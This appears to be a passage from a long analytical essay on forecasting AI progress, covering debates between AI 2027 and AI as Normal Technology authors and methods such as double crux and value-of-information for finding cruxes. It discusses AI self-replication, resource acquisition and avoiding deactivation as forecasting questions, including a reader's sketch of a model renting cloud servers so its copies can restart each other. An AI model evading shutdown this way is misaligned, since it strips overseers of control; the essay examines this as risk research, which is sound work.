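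These were the easiest parts of Erdil's scenario to check, but he based his long timeline on AI's trouble with long tasks. There is newer evidence on that too. In 2025 Kokotajlo told him that AI agents could complete software tasks that took people 40 minutes about half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 200 days. At that rate it would have reached between two and three hours a year later. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks can't measure such lengths reliably. Completing software tasks half the time is still far from doing a remote job, but METR's estimate is well above the trend Kokotajlo cited.

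Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo's story was too fast for 2024, though not by a huge amount. Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant it as his median, which was about a year later. In a more recent comment, he judged that the world was at roughly stage 4, a few months behind the story.

If so, the table shows that his forecast didn't change as he had predicted. In 2023 he said that at stage 4 he would be 90% confident of AGI by 2027. Yet his April 2026 median for the Automated Coder, which he expects to come before AGI, implies that he put AGI by 2027 at well under 50%. The delay of a few months explains some of this, and he may have learned other things that counted against a fast finish. The stages were also vague enough that Cotra doubted at the time whether anyone could tell when they had happened. Still, he wrote the story and judged how far it had come himself, so I would be cautious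 about anyone's claim to know in advance how much a piece of evidence will change their forecast.

### A conversation among friends?

One objection is that the people in these dialogues already agree about too much. Cotra took part in both exchanges and is married to Christiano. She and Kokotajlo started from the same model, which she had helped create, and even Erdil gave it a 50% chance of being right. When Cotra listed the people whose forecasts had been better than hers, nearly all of them worked on AI safety or at AI companies. Three people with this much in common could agree on a summary while sharing a mistake that none of them would notice.

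The participants can reply that they still gave answers ranging from 4 years to 40 despite their shared assumptions. Common ground also saved time. Erdil knew Cotra's model well enough to work out what he would believe if he accepted it, so he could say exactly where his forecast diverged from hers. Someone unfamiliar with the model would have needed most of the three hours to get that far.

Publishing a dialogue also lets readers join the discussion. One reader argued that AI wouldn't be able to do 99% of remote jobs within four years because it lacked long-term memory and couldn't work through a week-long project by trial and error. Kokotajlo replied that he already saw progress on both, and would admit that he had been "totally wrong about something" if it didn't continue. Another reader returned to the energy question, which the participants had dropped, and noted that world energy use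 had never doubled in less than about 18 years, while a thousandfold increase in 20 years would require a doubling every two. Defenders of the forecast answered that superintelligent machines could build an economy that grows much faster than any people have built, which was the assumption the reader found incredible.

Outsiders can also share their views with the participants in private. Cotra said in 2025 that many sceptics had told her AI was too unreliable for people to use widely, and that she had become less dismissive of this view because it matched her own experience. Kokotajlo remained dismissive. He expected AI to be unreliable right up until it had automated AI research.

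But comments come after the conversation, and nobody has to answer them. The participants choose what to discuss, and they naturally choose the points they disagree on. When Habryka asked whether governments or cautious companies might slow AI down, Kokotajlo said he was "guilty of assuming" that they wouldn't slow it by more than a year. He hadn't looked into it because his opponents had always disagreed with him by decades. Erdil and Cotra counted this possibility among the many things that might cause delay, and the conversation moved on.

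## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The forecasters in the 2023 dialogue knew each other's models well. In 2025, two teams with much less in common wrote an article together. Their rival accounts of AI's future, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, had coincidentally appeared within two weeks of each other, and many readers saw them as opposite ends of the debate.

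### Two accounts of the next decade

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It presented their best guess as a story with two endings, one where the race to build AI continues and one where it slows down. The prediction depends on AI automating AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. This would happen inside a few companies that face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so it wouldn't matter much if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt AI.

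Twelve days later, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. They argue that AI helps or harms people only once someone deploys it, and that deployment is slow. Companies have to turn a new ability into a reliable product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could safely expand road tests only gradually. They think a more capable system doesn't remove such limits, because most of them lie outside the system.

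### From rebuttals to a joint article

The two teams first argued in podcasts and essays. The longest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor was the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims. It argues that adoption looked slow to them because they were watching the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take decades to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT themselves, and one study found that 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI's need for real-world practice will slow it down. The essay replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that this need would slow AI much less if it learned from experience as efficiently as people do.

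In its reply, the AI Futures team called self-improvement the main disagreement and objected that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation of AI research would increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures team agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

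In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined to answer the reply point by point. They thought it mostly failed to address their views because it misidentified the key points of disagreement. They had hardly discussed self-improvement in their original essay because they don't think self-improvement can overcome barriers outside the AI system. They also thought demands for a scenario of 2035 or 2045 made sense only to people who already believed in scenario forecasting.

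The guide, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also argues that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between the two views, because each is a coherent account of how technology affects society. People who take pieces from both may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accepted that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

This argument is only partly convincing. The same guide explains that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Many readers have done so. A person can also be unsure which of two coherent models is right without mixing them, as Erdil was in the 2023 dialogue. But the guide is right that the two teams disagreed even about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor countered figures like the 76% with a survey in which most doctors used AI,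 but often just to transcribe their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to about 12% in a year.

By then a joint article was already under way. In July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had attended a two-day workshop, where the participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others, who rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk on 12 November.

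### What they agreed on

The article lists eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply. The main shared forecasts are:

| Shared forecast | Date | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI). | "In the next few years"; "possible" by 2027 or 2028 for all those in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high scores make a job easy to automate. |
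| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. | End of 2029 | The AI 2027 team expects a fix, probably within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not make scientific discoveries independently. | Early 2029 | The AI 2027 team agrees "only barely". |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. | None | They disagree about how much bigger. |

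The authors commit themselves to little outside the third row. In the flight forecast, they say that none of them would be "that surprised" by failure, which is compatible with success, and they call the 2027 or 2028 date for benchmarks only "possible". The article gives no probabilities except the AI 2027 authors' medians for strong AGI, which were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland.

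The shared policy proposals don't predict anything, but they are specific enough for anyone to check whether a given law would put them into practice. The authors want frontier companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test systems both during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. Governments should hire people who understand AI and watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret. The authors would bar current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on its own. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

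Some of the agreement comes from the definitions. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Strong AGI would, by definition, adapt to new work better than top humans, so it would also be better at the jobs that displaced workers move to. Two people can accept this and still disagree about whether anyone will build such a system. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous without expecting one.

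The first claim does have some content, though. The authors say that when AI automates part of AI research, other parts will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up "but not dramatically so". Evidence on this appeared in late 2026.

### What stayed in dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger. They think it would have to learn from working in the real world, which takes time. The AI 2027 team see today's systems as early signs of strong AGI. They think it more likely than not that, within a decade, AI research will be fully automated and superintelligence will follow.

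Both teams want ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect these methods to stop working once AI is far more capable than people, so they think alignment will eventually be essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and not especially hard.

The two sides don't agree on the strongest policy measures. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against what they call extraordinary government intervention, such as stopping companies from releasing models because of harms that haven't yet happened. They prefer spending on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

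### What would change their minds

A reader commenting on the joint article asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's views. The article doesn't answer this, although its authors said they were working on measures to tell the two futures apart.

Narayanan had already given some answers in April 2025, in a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in both of the earlier dialogues. He distrusts questions with neat yes-or-no answers because they tend to be narrow. He would rather collect many indicators for each worldview and let people judge which one fits better. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed several:

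- **A personal assistant.** Cotra asked about a fairly general one, appearing in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights "out of the box" and worked well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would "definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation.
- **A reliable but uneconomic agent.** If a small team built an agent that could be trusted with shopping or planning a wedding, he would find it "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He expected costs to fall quickly.
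- **Learning in the laboratory.** He would count it against his view if AI learned a practical skill, such as driving, almost entirely in simulation, or if training on games carried over to open-ended tasks.
- **Trust inside AI companies.** If companies rapidly began letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money, this would substantially change his views.

The assistant matters to him because it would have to overcome about half a dozen barriers at once, including unreliability, cost, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the AI reads. When GPT-4 came out, he said, everyone expected such assistants within a week because they thought only capability was missing. If all the barriers fell within a year or two, even for a single application, he would want to know how it had happened so fast.

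Narayanan and Kapoor have since named two more conditions. In their September guide, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the joint article, they accept that strong AGI within ten years would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful. But a disappointing or impressive new model shouldn't change anyone's view of their thesis, because they never claimed that AI's abilities would stop improving.

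The AI 2027 authors have been less explicit about what would change their minds, but their regular forecast updates show what has changed them so far. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project explained that the length of coding tasks AI could do was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because one new model impressed him so much. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and those companies' revenue. Slow adoption by hospitals would presumably have little effect on their forecasts.

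### The indicators in late 2026

Assistants that do the tasks Cotra listed now exist. Early in 2026, people were using OpenClaw to send emails, manage calendars and book flights from their usual chat apps, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. But many had set it up badly. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that users were leaving its control panel open to the internet, where a stranger could read every password and key it used and impersonate its owner. OpenClaw was therefore far from working safely out of the box. In the autumn, OpenAI released Dots, an always-on agent for subscribers to its Pro plan. In *AI #188*, the blogger Zvi was still testing it and hadn't decided whether it was useful.

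What Narayanan said would shift his view has partly happened. It is harder to say whether these assistants are reliable enough, and the final judgement is his because one condition was that he would want to use one himself. In July 2026, months after OpenClaw became popular, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework was still correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

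AI agents have also made progress on long tasks. In May, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. In one of the tests they helped develop, an agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it on Apple's App Store almost unaided, for about $1,000 and with two errors, according to daily.dev's *Open world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. That agent resembles the costly but capable one Narayanan had in mind, but a single run can't establish reliability.

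The evidence on self-improvement is the most important and the most disputed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to roughly 75%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. By the AI 2027 team's own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted for that date.

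On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world.

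If METR's estimate is right, AI research is speeding up more than the joint article suggests, although "not dramatically" is too vague for us to be sure. But METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and the low end would be unremarkable. As evidence on the other side, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He found that at OpenAI the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario. His data don't directly contradict METR's estimate, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

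### What a joint statement adds to a dialogue

Everyone who signs a joint statement has to accept every sentence in it, so neither side can caricature the other. Speakers in a dialogue answer only for their own words. Critics of *AI 2027* can no longer say that its authors expect every job to vanish by 2029, and nobody can fairly say that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a fad.

The joint article also includes a timeline from Narayanan and Kapoor, who had avoided giving one. The AI Futures team had complained about this, and had guessed from the pair's analogy with electricity that they meant 50 to 100 years. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They still don't give a probability, but events could prove this claim wrong.

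The article leaves out the reasoning. When Cotra talked to Narayanan, she realised that they were asking different questions. He was thinking about how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, including its most cautious parts, while she was worried about where the first explosive consequences might appear. None of the article's eleven points explains the disagreement as well as this difference does. The authors' claim that they agree more than they disagree also depends on their focusing mainly on the next few years, before their forecasts diverge most.

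There is little sign that writing the article changed anyone's forecast. The AI 2027 authors had moved their medians later since April 2025: Kokotajlo from 2028 to 2030, Larsen from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland from 2031 to 2035. This narrowed the gap a little, but they attributed the shift to events and a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor reported no change. The people at the workshop were surprised by how similar their opponents' expectations for the next few years were to their own.

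Kokotajlo has since abandoned the most definite of the shared forecasts. In November 2025, he agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, his opponent in the episode, put the chance at about 20%. If Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the forecast they signed, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement that they couldn't find at the workshop.

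## Finding and weighing the questions that divide the two sides

The two teams that wrote the joint article found no near-term question that strongly divided them. Other opponents have found questions that mattered to only one side, such as transfer between video games, which mattered to Erdil but not to Kokotajlo. Ideally a question matters to both sides, and they need to expect different answers.

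### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning at workshops, developed an exercise called double crux. It is for two people who disagree and would both like to know who is right. It goes roughly like this:

1. They state the disagreement precisely enough to be sure that they have one.
2. Each lists the beliefs behind their own view and asks of each belief, "If I found out this was false, would I change my mind?" If the answer is yes, the belief is a crux for that person.
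3. They compare lists and look for a double crux, a claim that one of them believes and the other doesn't, and whose answer would change either person's conclusion.
4. They drop the original dispute and argue about the double crux instead, repeating the steps until they reach something they can check.

Suppose Ana thinks that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe and Ben doesn't. Ben says he would start to worry if AI systems could copy themselves onto other computers and evade attempts to shut them down. Ana says she would worry much less if years went by and no system could do this. They can now discuss what AI systems can do and how to test them, instead of exchanging historical analogies.

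Double crux works badly when a view rests on many small reasons, because giving up any one of them barely changes the view. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's views were roughly like this in 2023. Double crux also treats a change of mind as all or nothing. Most forecasters would shift by a few points on learning the answer to a question, and the exercise gives them no way to compare these shifts or account for how likely each answer is.

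### How much an answer would tell one person

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure such shifts in an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. They mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two measures of how good a crux is.

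For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because a consistent person's present forecast is a weighted average of the two:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Here $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is a yes to the question. Suppose Ana puts the catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some good news will arrive by 2030, which would lower her forecast to 6.2%. Without it, her forecast would rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, her current forecast. Ana therefore can't expect the answer to raise or lower her forecast on average, because if she could, she should change it today.

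She can expect to become less uncertain, though, and the value of information (VOI) measures by how much. The values that Rosenberg and colleagues report match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when a person is sure either way and highest at 50%:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$$\text{VOI} = H\big(P(U)\big) - P(C)\,H\big(P(U \mid C)\big) - P(\text{not } C)\,H\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\big)$$

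At 25%, Ana's entropy is 0.811 bits. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering her forecast to 6.2%, where her entropy would be 0.335 bits, and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%, where it would be 0.878 bits. Her expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits. The VOI is the expected reduction, 0.042 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so the question is worth about 5% of the maximum. Its value comes from the 20% chance of the lower forecast, since the more likely answer would leave her slightly less sure than she is now.

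Ana's numbers illustrate a good question in the project. Each participant's most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. A sceptic at 1% would get about that much from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes raised their forecast to 3.4% and a no lowered it to 0.4%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They compare each question with the maximum because the sceptics had so little uncertainty to begin with. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

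VOI also separates how much an event would change someone's forecast from how likely the event is, which people often conflate when they talk about cruxes. One of the project's questions was whether AI would kill large numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only a 0.25% chance. The question's VOI for the sceptics was therefore about 0.01% of the maximum. The researchers call such an event a red flag. It would matter a great deal if it happened, but a sceptic who waits for it will probably learn nothing.

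### How much an answer would narrow a gap

A question can be very informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between them. Suppose Ana's forecast is now 20% and Ben's is 1%, and a yes to some question would worry them both.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
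| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If the answer is yes | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
| If the answer is no | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |

Ana gives a yes 60% and Ben gives it 10%. To combine these, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ana's odds are 3:2 and Ben's are 1:9, which gives a joint probability of 29%. The expected gap is 0.29 × 24.5 + 0.71 × 4.5, or about 10.3 points, so the question should nearly halve their disagreement. (A plain average of the two probabilities, 35%, would give 11.5 points.)

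Ana and Ben each expect the other to move. Ana expects to stay at 20% on average and Ben to rise from 1% to 3.5%. Ben expects to stay at 1% and Ana to fall to 7.5%.

Now suppose Ben also gives a yes 60%. To stay at 1% overall, he might go to 1.5% after a yes and 0.25% after a no. The gap would then be 28.5 points after a yes and 4.75 after a no, and 0.6 × 28.5 + 0.4 × 4.75 is exactly 19. The answer would still tell Ana a great deal, but it can't be expected to bring her closer to Ben. A little algebra shows that this isn't a coincidence:

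$$\text{expected narrowing} = (c_A - w)(a_1 - a_0) + (w - c_B)(b_1 - b_0)$$

Ana and Ben give a yes the probabilities $c_A$ and $c_B$, and $w$ is their joint probability. Ana's forecast would be $a_1$ after a yes and $a_0$ after a no, and Ben's would be $b_1$ or $b_0$. If they give a yes the same probability, $w$ is equal to it as well, both brackets are zero and no narrowing is left. (The formula assumes that Ana remains the more worried of the two. If one of the answers would reverse their order, equal probabilities would make the expected gap grow.)

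The formula also shows whether the answer to a question is likely to narrow or widen the disagreement. The answer should narrow it if Ana thinks bad news is more likely than Ben does. It will tend to widen it if she thinks good news is more likely than he does, because the good news will probably not come.

In the best case, two people agree on what an event would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and lower it to below 1% if it didn't. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would settle almost their whole dispute.

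### The best shared question

No real question came close to that. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising few dozen. The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies to copy themselves autonomously, could acquire resources, and could avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would narrow the gap most.

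For the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the expected narrowing was small:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | about 30 |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% | about 19 |

Rosenberg and colleagues report that learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5%. Weighting the gaps in the table by the pair's joint probability of 22% gives 21.7 points instead. The published figure seems to come from applying a percentage from their logarithmic measure to a gap in points, but the gap narrows by about one point by either calculation.

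Nearly all of that point comes from Yael worrying less if evaluators don't find the dangerous abilities. If they did find them, she would worry more, Blake would hardly react, and the two would end up further apart than they are today. The median sceptic would react more than Blake, with a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1%, but a very large gap would remain.

One sceptic explained why a yes wouldn't impress him. A model might only barely have the three abilities, being able to escape doesn't mean any model has escaped or wants to harm people, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. Their median forecast assuming a yes was 25%, the same as their median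 at the start of the project.

Another question whose answer should bring the two groups closer together was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself.

The best crux can't resolve as "no" until 31 December 2030. It could resolve as "yes" earlier, but only if an evaluator found all three abilities in leading models. METR's much-quoted estimates of the length of software tasks AI can complete don't settle this, because they don't measure whether a model can copy itself or avoid being switched off. The wording may also be ambiguous. One reader asked whether a model "avoids deactivation" if it rents servers from several cloud companies so that its copies can restart each other, or whether it must break into secured computing clusters and hide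 there. Breaking in and hiding would be far harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware.

### Questions that moved one side or neither

The concerned participants and the sceptics would learn the most from largely different questions. The table gives group medians. The middle columns show the chance of a yes, then the forecast of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. The last column shows each question's effect on the median pair's disagreement, as a share of the largest possible effect.

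| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find the three dangerous abilities? | 25%; 25% or 23% | 1%; 1% or 0.1% | Narrows, 5.4% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved? | 20%; 6% or 32% | 3%; 0.1% either way | Widens, 10.3% |
| Will two major powers be at declared war with each other for at least a year? | 11.5%; 40% or 19% | 2%; 0.2% or 0.12% | Narrows, 2.1% |
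| Will a solution to the alignment problem exist in principle? | 5%; 2% or 24% | 5%; 0.1% either way | Widens, 2.0% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30%; 28% or 17% | 5%; 1% or 0.02% | Narrows, 0.6% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 40%; 25% either way | 20%; 0.75% or 0.19% | None |
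| Will the US require testing of AI systems before release? | 80%; 21% either way | 10%; 0.1% either way | Almost none |

The concerned participants wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technology, because many of them thought killing every human would be extremely hard even for a hostile AI. The sceptics would also have learned something if an AI had deliberately swung an election, or if a developer had tried to shut down an expensive system because it was seeking power.

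For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The researchers doubt that this is simple deference. If people become worried, they have probably seen something that would also worry those who trust their reasoning. But the question is of limited use as a crux because it doesn't identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. Neither group trusted the other's experts as much as its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore the result.

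That question also shows how an answer can drive people apart. Riley, a concerned participant with a forecast of 30%, thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would become much less worried. He would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was practically zero, wouldn't move in either case. The researchers probably won't become much less worried, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

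Several popular topics turned out not to matter. Six questions had no value at all to the median person in either group. One was the question about testing before release, on which the two groups' forecasts were 70 points apart. Neither median participant would have changed their view of the risk after learning the answer. The other five were:

- whether AI would write at least five academic review articles and five top-ten phone apps on its own
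- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether Democrats and Republicans would come to differ sharply on the importance of AI
- whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental goals, meaning goals such as self-preservation that help with almost any other aim
- whether at least 40% of a panel of experts from other sciences would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals

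Participants pointed out that the US economy had grown at about 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI. The two questions about instrumental goals may have failed because of their wording, since both groups considered the idea important and the related question about evaluators did well. One concerned participant thought four demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

The researchers also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. For the median concerned participant, this question was more informative than any about the years to 2030, but it was also one of the questions most likely to widen the gap between the two sides. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as proof that AI had become extremely powerful, and others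 as proof that people had managed to control it. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether explosive growth would come before superhuman AI, but even a clear answer might leave people disagreeing about the danger.

### Why the questions explained so little

One reason is that the disagreement spans the next four centuries, and not much that happens by 2030 could settle it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median forecast was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics). But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Many sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that society might choose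 not to deploy the most powerful systems.

The researchers also considered each question separately and didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together. A world in which AI copies itself across the internet would probably contain other surprises, so the combined effect of several questions could be considerably larger than 5%, although related questions would provide some of the same information.

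Opponents may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory result that only technically counts. They might react the same way to the same event, but would appear to disagree about its meaning because their conditional forecasts differ.

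The answers were unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI incidents, their median forecast of catastrophe given a yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any incidents. One of them said 90% and another 6%. With only 11 people on each side, the researchers couldn't reliably rank many of the questions against each other. I trust the broad pattern, that the two groups want to know different things, much more than the order of the questions.

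### Extracting disagreements from interviews

Both double crux and the Institute's method need opponents who are willing to cooperate. Three researchers have looked for the dividing questions without such cooperation, by using language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. They first published their analysis in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised version covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, which appeared between April 2018 and March 2026.

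The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then break the summary into conclusions and the premises that support them. They label each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. At most steps, DeepSeek and Claude work separately, then GPT-4.1 compares their answers and makes the final decision.

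The researchers looked for disagreements about existential risk by pairing every optimistic line of reasoning with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. They used the models to check whether the same person could hold both conclusions. The models classified 7,526 pairs as incompatible and searched them for the premises that clashed. They then picked out the root clashes, which don't depend on any other clash.

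The pair of LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are about as far apart as they can be, shows what comes out. The models found seven clashes between them, of which three were roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems defeat rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure?
- Does the long history of countermeasures to new technology apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

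The other four, including a dispute over whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine, depended on the first. The models found no clash of values between the two men.

Across all the pairs on existential risk, the two sides clashed over forecasts and causes much more often than the number of such premises would suggest:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root clashes |
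|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. The Institute's project supports the finding about values. One sceptic in the project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

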